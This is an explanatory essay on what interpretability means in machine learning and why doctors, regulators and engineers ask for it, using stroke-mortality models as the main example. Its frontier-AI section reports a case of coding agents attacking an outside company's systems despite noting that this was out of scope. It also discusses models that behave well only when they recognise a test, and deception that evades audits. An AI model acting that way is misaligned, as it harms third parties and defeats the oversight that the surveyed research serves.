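# Why experts ask for interpretable models, and what "interpretability" means

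## Accurate models that nobody can read

In machine learning, interpretability is a person's ability to understand a model or its outputs, though researchers dispute exactly what the word covers. It matters because some of the most accurate models work in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. Doctors, judges, engineers and regulators must still decide whether to rely on these models, and many ask for an explanation first.

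A model in this sense is a formula that turns facts about a case into a prediction. In machine learning, a programmer chooses only the formula's general form. A training program then adjusts the numbers in it, called parameters, until the predictions fit the known outcomes of many past cases.

### Training and testing a model of death after stroke

Wang, Rudd and colleagues (2022), in *Risk prediction of 30-day mortality after stroke using machine learning*, built several models that predict whether a stroke patient will die in hospital within 30 days. Their data came from the national stroke register for England, Wales and Northern Ireland and covered 488,947 patients, of whom 60,362 (about 12%) had died in hospital within 30 days. The researchers used 30 facts about each patient that staff had collected around arrival and in the first 24 hours, including age, sex, type of stroke, disability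 before the stroke and a standard score of stroke severity.

They trained the models on 358,588 patients, a random 80% of those from 2013 to 2018. They held back the other 89,649 and all 40,711 patients from 2019. Holding cases back is the central precaution in machine learning because a model with enough parameters can memorize the answers in its training data, so a high score on those cases is no evidence that it will predict well for new patients.

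One of the main measures was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best model scored 0.895 on the 2019 patients. It used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, scored 0.886 with the same 30 facts and 0.854 with only four.

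The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so halving every predicted risk would not change it. The researchers therefore also checked calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the patients assigned a 10% risk die. The models were well calibrated for patients at low and moderate risk, but underestimated risk by about 1% for those above 15%.

### What the score leaves out

The stroke models score well on these measures, but the scores are based on recorded outcomes, and this register had no record of deaths outside hospital. A patient who went home and died there counts as a survivor in both the training and held-out cases. Suppose that very frail patients of a certain kind often go home for their last days. Training would then lower their predicted risk, and the score would go up. Swedish figures give an idea of how many deaths such a register could miss. In Wang, Otieno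 and colleagues (2023), *Developing and externally validating a machine learning risk prediction model*, 13.1% of stroke patients died within 30 days and 10.8% died in hospital in that time, so more than one death in six happened outside hospital.

A model's intended use can also conflict with its accuracy. Wang and colleagues meant their models partly as benchmarks. If more patients die at a hospital than the model predicts, the hospital's care may need attention. The 30 facts include the hour and the day of the week of admission. If some hospitals give worse care at weekends, a model that assigns weekend patients a higher risk will predict deaths better, but it will also make the worse care harder to detect, because it raises the number of deaths expected at those hospitals. Testing on held-out patients, however many, cannot settle whether the day of the week belongs in the formula, because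 that depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the usual scores are calculated from only predictions and true outcomes, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something those scores do not measure. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be ethical and legal as well as to bring in productive staff, but can seldom express ethics and legality as a quantity for a training program to optimise.

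A model that is accurate in one hospital may be less accurate in other hospitals or countries. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Value of Machine Learning for Poststroke Mortality Risk*, reviewed 68 studies of models that predict death after stroke. For deaths in hospital, the average C-index (the same as the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.815 when researchers tested on data from the same source as the training cases, and 0.727 when they tested on data from elsewhere. The two averages cover different sets of models, so the gap does not measure a drop in any single model's performance. The reviewers found no such gap for deaths outside hospital. Only 13 of the 68 studies included an independent test on data from elsewhere, and the reviewers rated 35 at high risk of bias.

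The British team did test its model abroad, on 128,360 Swedish patients, after cutting it to the 13 variables that the British and Swedish registers share. It reached an AUC of 0.861, against 0.852 on British patients from 2019, although it slightly overestimated the risk of dying in hospital. So some models stay accurate in another country, but a model's score on patients from its own country does little to predict whether it will.

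### From parameters to a prediction

Logistic regression is the easiest of these methods to follow by hand. It has roughly one parameter for each fact, plus a constant. It makes a prediction by multiplying each fact by its parameter, then adding up the results and the constant. The total is a log-odds rather than a probability, since it can be any number, positive or negative.

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). A risk of 50% means odds of 1, and a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. To get from log-odds L back to a probability, use

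p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose some fact about a patient shifts the log-odds by −1. A patient at 50% risk has log-odds of 0, so the shift takes the log-odds to −1 and the risk to 1 / (1 + 2.718), or about 27%. The same shift takes a patient from 90% to about 77%, and a patient at the register's average of 12% to about 5%. A shift of −1 always divides the odds by 2.718, but its effect on the risk depends on where the patient started, so a parameter can't be read as a fixed number of percentage points.

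A clinician with a calculator could work through the 30-fact logistic regression for one patient. XGBoost also adds up contributions to the log-odds, one from each tree. But the same fact, such as age, can appear in many trees, each time in combination with other facts, so no single number in the model gives the effect of age on the risk.

A neural network does much more multiplying and adding, using layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own parameters (most of which are called weights), adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. In a network for brain scans, the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel and the final output the log-odds of death. The thousands or millions of values in between are called learned features. They are produced by training rather than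 chosen by a person, and they have no names.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are neural networks that take in text and predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They write by doing this repeatedly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of such models, lists 1.6 trillion parameters in 61 layers for the larger version. The model uses about 49 billion of them for each token. A person reading one parameter per second, without sleep, would need about 1,550 years to read those used for a single token.

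### Complexity and secrecy

A model is opaque, or a black box, when a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two causes, which need different remedies. The function may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret.

A model can be complex because of its size, as with the 49 billion parameters, or because of the features it has learned, and one can occur without the other. A network with a few hundred parameters would fit on a page but could still baffle a reader who has no words for what its intermediate values respond to. By contrast, every input to the XGBoost stroke model has a plain name, but the model is hard to read because of the number of trees and the ways they combine the inputs.

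Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company does not publish the formula, though Rudin cites evidence that it is not complicated. The program does not consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this. Publishing the formula would help a lot in this case, since a judge could see from the list of inputs that the seriousness of the charge was missing.

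Publishing a model achieves far less when it is a large language model. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Outsiders can now download and study the weights, which helps research, but they still cannot read them the way a judge could read a short formula.

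Some models are both secret and too complicated to understand, including commercial language models whose owners let outsiders send in text and read the replies but don't release the parameters. Rudin also points out that secrecy can encourage complexity. Competitors can easily reconstruct a very simple secret formula, so a company that sells predictions has a reason to make its formula complicated. An investigator studying a complicated public model at least knows which variables go in and what form the calculation takes, but may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret one. A law, a contract or a court order can end secrecy, but a model with a trillion parameters would still be too complicated to understand.

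### What explanations are for, and who wants them

People ask for explanations of opaque models for three main purposes: acceptance, accreditation and diagnosis.

Acceptance concerns the expert who will use the model. A stroke physician who sees a predicted risk of 40% has to decide whether it should change anything, such as what to tell the family. Wang and colleagues judged that for data in tables, such as theirs, the readability of logistic regression outweighs the small gain in accuracy from machine learning. But they blamed clinicians' incomplete acceptance of machine learning on poor reporting, too few tests on outside data and a lack of guidelines. Explaining the model's output would not fix these problems.

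Accreditation is an authority's formal acceptance of a model for a stated use, and it includes certification and regulatory approval. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, treats interpretability as one way to provide assurance that a system will be safe enough. The authority's needs depend on the project. Developers must be able to explain past events if the law requires an account of an accident, but they may care more about predicting what the model will do if no accident is tolerable.

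Diagnosis here means finding out what is wrong with the model, not with the patient. An engineer worried about the deaths missing from the stroke register would look for frail patients with implausibly low predicted risks, and then for the facts that lowered those predictions. Ward's guidance lists the same kind of work: finding the conditions in which a model performs badly, the gaps in its data and the causes of its mistakes.

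Different people have these different purposes. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that one should always ask to whom a system is interpretable, and they sort people by role. In their medical scenario, the clinician enters the patient's data, receives the output and acts on it, and so needs reasons for that particular output. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the doctor or the patient really makes the decision. Engineers want to improve the system, so they need information about its inner workings as well as explanations of single outputs. Ward similarly says that developers generally need to understand the logic of the whole model, while end-users need explanations of individual decisions.

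An examiner audits or investigates the system. In the medical case, Tomsett and colleagues name the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Examiners often start work after a complaint or a death, and must establish what the system output at the time and why. Either someone must have stored the explanations with the outputs, or the system must be able to reproduce them. Reproducing them can take a lot of resources if the model has kept changing.

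The affected person, in this case the patient, may want to know the reason for a decision in order to challenge it or to get a different one next time. This can conflict with the interests of the others. If a bank tells loan applicants exactly how its model works, they may learn to game it. Tomsett and colleagues also include the people whose records went into the training data, who may ask what happens if they withdraw their records. A neural network stays the same until someone retrains it.

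People's roles are only a rough guide to their needs. One person can hold several roles, as Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), which examined 58 papers on interpretability systems and their users, argues that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they need. A physician who helped choose the 30 facts for a stroke model may ask the questions an engineer would ask about it, while a colleague on the same ward may only want to know why a particular patient's risk is so high.

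## The arguments that trust, accreditation and diagnosis need explanations

A physician may know how well a model scored on thousands of patients and still ask why it predicts such a high risk for one of them. Lipton traces such requests to a mismatch between the objective a model is trained on and what people want from it in use. For example, a medical researcher may want to know what causes a disease, but a model can predict the disease well from correlations alone. An online shop wants good recommendations next month, when it will stock products that aren't in the model's training data.

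Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue more generally that people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Sensors may leave a missile's position uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and calculate with it. Incompleteness means that the designers have left out something that matters and can't say how far the omission distorts the result. For example, a program that plans treatment to control cholesterol may ignore whether patients will keep taking the pills. More data of the same kind would make its predictions less uncertain but wouldn't correct this omission.

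People discover some gaps only later. For example, word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, picked up unintended gender bias from the text that the software learned from.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that an explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its flaws. Their examples include software that places advertisements, sorts mail by postal code or keeps aircraft from colliding. They add that researchers on fairness and privacy made rapid progress without interpretability once they had formal definitions to work with. Explanations are therefore a fallback for goals that nobody has yet turned into a measurement, and Doshi-Velez and Kim call them only one of the ways to make such gaps visible. Their argument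 shows that people sometimes need evidence beyond the test score, but not that this evidence has to be an explanation.

### Trust

The further argument about trust is that experts need explanations because they should rely on a model only if they have good reason to trust it. If the model is opaque, the argument goes, an explanation gives them that reason but a test score does not.

Lipton objects that whether trust requires an explanation depends on what trust means. If it means confidence that the model predicts well, high enough accuracy on held-out cases already justifies it, and an explanation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, an explanation may produce that feeling, but the feeling may serve no purpose.

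Ease of mind does have one practical use, since a model that doctors refuse to use cannot help their patients. But a developer could then persuade doctors to use a model with explanations that reassure them without being true. Lipton warns of this and compares it to college admissions, where officials have explained their decisions by citing applicants' leadership or originality, but journalists and social scientists have found racial or gender discrimination behind those decisions.

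The policy version of the argument has a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warns that people may not adopt AI systems for high-stakes work if the systems are not always reliable and secure. This concern about reliability supports work on interpretability only if explanations make systems more reliable or help people tell which systems are reliable.

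An overall score also doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a doctor and a model each misjudge 10 patients in 100. If they misjudge the same 10, the hospital loses no accuracy by letting the model decide alone. If they misjudge different patients, the doctor might catch the model's mistakes, so the hospital has a reason to keep the doctor involved. Lipton treats this as another sense of trust, a willingness to hand over control. But the hospital can check whether the mistakes overlap by comparing both sets of judgments with the patients' outcomes, without any explanation of how the model works.

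The best argument for explanations is that they can help people foresee failures under conditions that the test did not cover. Lipton's example is American credit scores. FICO trains its models with logistic regression, partly because it is interpretable, and one input is the borrower's debt ratio. Borrowers can improve this ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without spending more, which doesn't make them more able to repay. A test on past borrowers cannot show how much accuracy the model will lose once many people do this, but someone who knows which inputs raise the score can foresee the problem. Similarly, a doctor could foresee the harm from a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

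So an explanation can justify confidence in a model, or doubt about it, under conditions that have not yet arisen. For that, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, and someone must know enough about lending or medicine to foresee which of the model's patterns will stop holding.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors trust many treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone understood how it works, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain after half a century of use. The philosopher Alex John London uses this feature of medicine to argue that critics of opaque models hold them to a standard that medicine itself does not meet, since medical decisions rest on anecdote, experience and association as well as on known causes. He thinks doctors should first ask whether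 repeated tests show that a model works. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) summarise this objection and try to answer it in *Machine learning in medicine*.

Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped it early because these people had higher rates of cancer and death than the control group. If a hospital replaces an accurate opaque model with a less accurate readable one, some patients will get worse diagnoses, and the readable model's explanations may be no sounder than the theory behind radical mastectomy. London proposes that authorities approve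 each model only for the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

Yoon and colleagues reply that a drug is a poor parallel because a drug does not make decisions. A phone app that screens for diabetic eye disease where there are no eye specialists does a doctor's job, and someone has to be accountable for its mistakes. They imagine a well-tested model that mistakes COVID-19 for a common cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. A physician who understood the model's faulty reasoning and followed it anyway would deserve more of the blame than one who had no way of seeing it. This shows that explanations affect who is accountable, but not that they make patients safer. An explanation that a busy physician has no time to examine might do little except shift the blame to the physician.

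Their point about bias is stronger. A bias that runs through all the data does not show up in the score, just as the deaths missing from the stroke register did not. Yoon and colleagues cite a health-insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans every year, that was biased against Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered the bias by analysing large and detailed records, without seeing the algorithm's reasoning. Yoon and colleagues think that seeing it would have made the work much easier. The case supports London's view that explanations are not necessary, since the investigators managed without one. But few outsiders can get such records, and for the rest an easier method might be the only practical one.

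A model is also easier to revise than a drug. If an explanation points to an error, developers can retrain the model and test it again on a computer, while a drug company may have to start on a new compound. Knowing how a model works can therefore help the people who maintain it right away, even though knowing how aspirin works was of little use to a patient with a headache.

### Trust from experience

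People also come to trust devices by watching them work. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, mentions heart patients who check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker and gradually learn to rely on the device. Shen uses this observation to argue formally that trust does not require interpretability.

To trust a model, on this account, is to expect it to fulfil a "contract", which consists of one or more tasks, a range of cases and a standard of success. The model's trustworthiness is a probability,

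P(S = 1 | B),

where S = 1 means that the model fulfils the contract and B is all the available evidence about its behaviour. Someone with query access, who can submit any inputs and read the outputs, can run the model on cases from the contract and count the failures. That is enough to estimate the probability, so internal access is unnecessary. Shen adds that internal access is seldom enough without running the model. Programmers may trust a very short program after reading it, but they test long ones.

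The conclusion follows from the definitions, so the dispute is about contracts. Query access is enough only for someone who can say what counts as success and can obtain the right cases. Shen accepts that people sometimes can do neither and must infer the model's behaviour from other cases, and that interpretability has advantages in that situation. Someone who can read a model may find a serious flaw with little or no data, and may recognise that the model is unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates. Shen still advises people to work harder at stating goals in measurable terms. The main difference between the two positions is that Doshi-Velez and Kim doubt people can always do so.

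### Accreditation beyond the tested cases

An accrediting authority has to accept or refuse a model before the model has handled most of its cases. The authority needs reason to expect that the model will behave acceptably throughout its permitted use, but tests cover only some of the situations that will arise. If knowing how the model works helps predict its behaviour in the untested situations, the authority has a reason to ask for an explanation.

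Ruling out rare failures by testing takes a very large number of cases. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all of n independent cases drawn at random from the conditions of use is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So 10,000 cases without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above roughly 3 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above one in ten million would take about 30 million cases without a failure. The result also covers only the conditions that the cases came from. If nobody drove a self-driving car in snow, the calculation gives no information about its failure rate in snow. An examiner also can't test every possible case, because just 30 yes-or-no facts can occur in more than a billion combinations.

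Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, compare explaining a model to inspecting a structure, because both can show why it holds up in addition to how well it has done so far. An examiner could check whether a model of air flow respects known conservation laws and depends on physically meaningful quantities. They argue that a model that does is more likely to work in untested conditions. If it fails anyway, investigators would have evidence to follow, as they do after an aircraft accident. Vinuesa and colleagues want authorities to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", meaning that they would examine explanations as well as test results. This is a proposal for how certification might work, and they warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding.

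They also consider the objection that a perfect model would not need such an examination, and reply that perfect models are utopian. But an authority can accept an imperfect model. If the task is narrow and the acceptable failure rate is not too low, tests may be enough to show that the model meets that rate.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects more broadly that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and may be able to achieve that without interpreting the model. People who insist on interpretability are then treating one possible solution as if it were the problem.

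Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, describe several of these other routes. A lender can compare its loan decisions by race or sex, and may detect many small disparities that a person checking decisions one at a time would miss. Developers can also build a guarantee into a model. They can design a credit model so that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. Another kind of design limits how quickly the output can change:

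|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × d(x, y)

Here f(x) is the output for case x, d(x, y) is the distance between two cases, and K is a number that the designer fixes. If K is 0.5 and the output for a tested case was 0.2, the output for any untested case at a distance of 0.1 must lie between 0.15 and 0.25. The examiner can apply this guarantee without understanding any of the network's learned features, so explanations are not the only way to draw conclusions about untested cases from tested ones.

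These alternatives require someone to state the goal in advance. A lender who compares decisions by race and sex will not discover that the model treats an unexpected group badly. The limit on change keeps outputs steady, but they can still be wrong. Guarantees may also rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice, and forcing a model to meet the guarantees can make it less accurate. An explanation could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to measure, though it could not prove there were no others. Krishnan's objection therefore succeeds where people know exactly what they want to secure or prevent, but is weaker elsewhere.

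### Diagnosis

The argument from diagnosis requires less of explanations than the other two. An engineer who wants to repair a model needs to know why it fails, and a score shows only that it fails. Kim and Doshi-Velez make this point about monitoring. An operator who sees the error rate rise knows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a weakness in the model or an outside attack.

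Shen argues that engineers don't need explanations to debug a model. A bug is an unwanted output for some input, so they can find it by running the model. They can then try to fix it by changing the training data, the measure of error or the model's design, and most of the usual methods work without looking inside the model.

One of Shen's own examples suggests what such a view can add. An analysis of an image classifier found that it was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, presumably because the two often appeared together in its training pictures. The classifier is therefore likely to report sauce when a picture shows a spoon but no sauce, and to miss sauce when there is no spoon. An engineer with query access could confirm this by submitting pictures with the spoon removed, but would first have to suspect the spoon. Removing one object at a time from a picture of 20 objects takes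 only 20 tests, but if the fault depends on a combination of objects, there are more than a million combinations to try.

On this view, an explanation suggests possible causes of a fault, and the engineer tests them by experiment. The explanation can be incomplete or sometimes wrong and still save time. It does harm if it regularly points away from the true cause, because engineers may stop looking once they find something plausible. Researchers can plant faults on purpose and measure whether explanations lead engineers to them faster than other methods do.

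### The argument for frontier AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, head of Claude's maker, Anthropic, argued that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody understands how the most capable language models work. He wrote that this lack of understanding keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because developers cannot set firm limits on its errors. He added that the law requires mortgage lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

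Amodei also raises a difficulty for Shen's argument from experience. Shen treats a model as a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but such a function could still behave well on inputs that look like tests and badly on others. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence that a model is not deceptive. Amodei compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may yield some information but is plainly unreliable.

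Amodei's remedy is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be very likely to find many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, although Amodei himself bet that a true MRI would take 5 to 10 years. Researchers had found more than 30 million features, or combinations of internal values that match recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so they had probably found only a few percent. Anthropic also hoped the work would give it a commercial advantage, especially in industries where explanations are highly valued.

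VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that by September 2026 every leading developer had a team working to understand what its own AI was doing. They quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, and who wrote that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and that auditors would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones. They also describe how, that July, OpenAI's agents were given a coding benchmark to solve and instead attacked an outside company's systems. One agent had written in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope and that it should continue. Amodei had complained that nobody could catch a model "red-handed". Investigators came close to doing so in this case by reading ordinary text, but that would not work on a model whose written reasoning left out its real aims.

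In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) had already announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works on problems it considers critical to the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real aim. The post recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as questioning the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

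In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), drew on Anthropic's study of signs that a Claude model recognises when it is being tested. In that study, simple steering, which changes the network's intermediate values in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods. In an interview earlier that year, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees that some people hope for, but he thought the work had already produced things useful for safety.

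If Nanda is right, authorities cannot base the accreditation of large language models on understanding alone, but engineers can still use partial understanding to look for faults. A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can almost never predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep pursuing full understanding, but it is of little help to an authority that has to decide whether to accredit a model this year.

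### What each purpose requires of an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim call an explanation of one decision local and an explanation of the whole model global. They also suggest that the time available matters, since bedside decisions allow little. A stroke physician deciding what to tell a family needs a local explanation in clinical terms, within minutes. To judge whether the prediction holds for this patient, the physician also needs to know if it depends on something that has changed since the model was trained, such as the hospital's treatment. The physician has no time to check that the explanation is faithful to the model, so someone must test the explanation method beforehand.

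An accrediting authority can take months to review a model, but it needs a global explanation that holds for cases nobody has tested. A thousand faithful explanations of single decisions would not be enough if they all came from ordinary conditions, because the mechanism that causes an accident may operate only in rare conditions.

An engineer can start with an explanation of a single wrong prediction, even an incomplete one, because changing the suspected input and running the model again will test it. A method that identifies the true cause one time in three would be valuable to an engineer who can test every suggested cause, but dangerous for a physician who has to act on the first one.

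## What the word "interpretability" is taken to mean

A physician, an accrediting authority and an engineer can all ask for an interpretable model and mean different things by it. Researchers also use the term inconsistently. When Lipton examined the literature in 2016, he found that in many papers researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term or supporting the claim. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded that it was ill-defined, because researchers disagreed about why interpretability is wanted and which properties of a model provide it.

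### Lipton's critique

Lipton sorted the motives into five: trust, causality, transfer to new settings, informativeness and fairness. All of them arise when a test score leaves out something people care about, but they call for different information. A researcher interested in causes may treat a strong association in a regression model, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, as a hypothesis to test. An engineer worried about transfer wants to know whether the model will keep working in new conditions, including under deliberate attack. For example, an attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by making changes too small for a person to see.

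Someone who only wants useful information may be content with much less. Lipton imagines a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper and hears only the name of a conference, which gives the student little to reason with. A diagnostic model could help a doctor more by pointing to similar past cases, even if they revealed nothing about how the model works. But similar cases would be little help to a defendant who suspects that a risk score is racially biased. Lipton thinks the defendant needs an explanation whose claims can be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. He found little published work on contesting decisions.

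Papers also differ on which properties make a model interpretable. Some use the word to mean transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works. This can cover the whole calculation (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or the training procedure (algorithmic transparency). Others mean post-hoc explanations, which give information about a trained model but need not show how it works. Some authors call human decision-makers interpretable because they can explain themselves. But even people who explain their decisions well are not transparent, because nobody can follow the workings of a brain, and people may decide by one process and explain by another.

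### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a hospital records each patient's heart rate every hour for two days, and an engineer trains a logistic regression on the readings to predict death. To improve accuracy, the engineer converts the 48 readings into 500 calculated inputs, such as the logarithm of the ratio between two slopes. The model has algorithmic transparency, because under standard conditions its training provably reaches a single best set of parameters. It lacks decomposability, because nobody can say in plain words what many of the inputs mean. It is also hardly simulatable, because a person taking ten seconds per multiplication would need more than 80 minutes to work out one patient's risk.

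A neural network could take the 48 raw readings instead. Every nurse would understand its inputs, but nobody could prove in advance that its training would succeed. Lipton cites his own work on clinical records, in which linear models needed heavily engineered inputs to come close to the accuracy of neural networks. He concludes that linear models, which include logistic regression, are more interpretable than neural networks in some senses of the word but not in others.

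Plainly named inputs can mislead too. Lipton points out that a linear model may link flu vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether old age is also an input. The invented figures below show how this happens.

| Group | Vaccinated | Flu cases among them | Unvaccinated | Flu cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
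| All | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both age groups, but vaccinated people get flu more often overall because most of them are old. Vaccination would therefore have a positive parameter in a model without age as an input and a negative one in a model that includes age. A reader could understand every part of the first model and still draw the dangerous conclusion that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

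Lipton therefore asks anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to define the term. Researchers who claim a form of transparency can then demonstrate it directly, while those who offer post-hoc explanations should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. He also warns that demanding transparency can conflict with improving performance. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that matched human ability on a complex task, and developers who win doctors' trust with transparent models may put off larger improvements in care. He advises people to check, before they give up accuracy, that they are not just giving in to an institution's prejudice against new methods.

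Lipton also concluded that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially if developers adjust them until people like them. In the 2018 revision, he added that the literature had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a machine-learning system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms a person understands. This definition leaves open what counts as understandable, and they accept that explanation is still hard to define formally. They propose to make progress through experiments at three levels.

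Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors should try to diagnose it with the explanation, or at least perform a shortened version of the task. Researchers then measure the result, such as how many errors the doctors catch, and compare it with what doctors achieve using explanations written by other people. Similarly, they would judge software that gives homework hints by students' later test results.

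Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that people without special training can do, which makes it cheaper. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Participants may also have to say how the input would need to change to produce a different output.

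In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers measure a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs a model uses. This requires no experiments with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once such experiments have shown that the stand-in is good.

Their main rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Someone who says a method helps doctors should test it on doctors or on a closely related task, while someone who has found a faster way to train short decision trees needs only the formal measure. This meets Lipton's demand for evidence, but it does not reduce the number of meanings "interpretability" has. A fluent but false explanation could do well when people are asked which explanation they prefer, and badly when they have to predict the model's output. It is also unclear how to compare a model that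 uses few inputs with one that reasons from a few typical cases.

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to connect the levels with a large grid of real tasks and explanation methods, with each cell recording how well people did a task using a method. Statistical analysis of the grid might show which features of tasks and explanations matter, so that researchers could test those features more easily. But each cell requires an experiment in a real application, and researchers have tended to avoid such experiments. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, adopts the three levels but reports that application-grounded evaluation is rare in its field because it takes a long time and applies to only one use.

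The survey also uses "functionally-grounded" more narrowly, for tests of faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model). Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term for tests based on any formal proxy for explanation quality, including brevity, and a brief explanation can be quite unfaithful. One of the terms meant to clear up the confusion had therefore acquired a second meaning within five years.

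### Interpretable to whom?

Another response is to stop looking for a single property. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, concluded that there are different types of intelligibility for different people and uses, and that designers should proceed differently depending on whose understanding they need. On this view, whether a model is interpretable depends on who is trying to understand it, such as engineers, users or the people it affects, and on what they want to do.

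This explains why the motives on Lipton's list conflict, and it gives hospitals and regulators a better question to ask, but it does not supply a test. Araújo, Maia and Pedrini (2025), in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position*, endorse measuring interpretability against each audience's goals but say that clear criteria are still lacking.

Araújo and colleagues aim for simulatability, meaning that a person can predict a model's output for new inputs from its previous outputs. They pursue it by asking models many questions about simple pictures, such as where an object is. Lipton uses the word to mean that a person can work through the model's calculation. Someone could achieve the first kind of simulatability with query access alone, for a model of any size, without learning anything about how the model works.

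### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

The meaning of the related word "explainable" is no more settled. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) compared published definitions and listed six papers that treat the two words as synonyms and eight that distinguish them. Lipton's usage is hard to classify, and they cite him in one passage among those who use the words interchangeably and in another among those who distinguish them.

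Writers who distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable" do so in different ways. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form keeps it useful to someone or true to what people know about the subject. She uses "explanation" only for an account of a black box that is produced afterwards and may be wrong. Gilpin and colleagues, whom Araújo and colleagues follow, treat every explainable model as interpretable, but not the reverse. Graziani and colleagues tried to settle the matter by consulting experts from the technical and social sciences, 18 of whom were invited to an online meeting in April 2021. They propose that interpreting a system means making the whole process behind its outputs understandable to a person, while explaining it means saying precisely which features or concepts it used.

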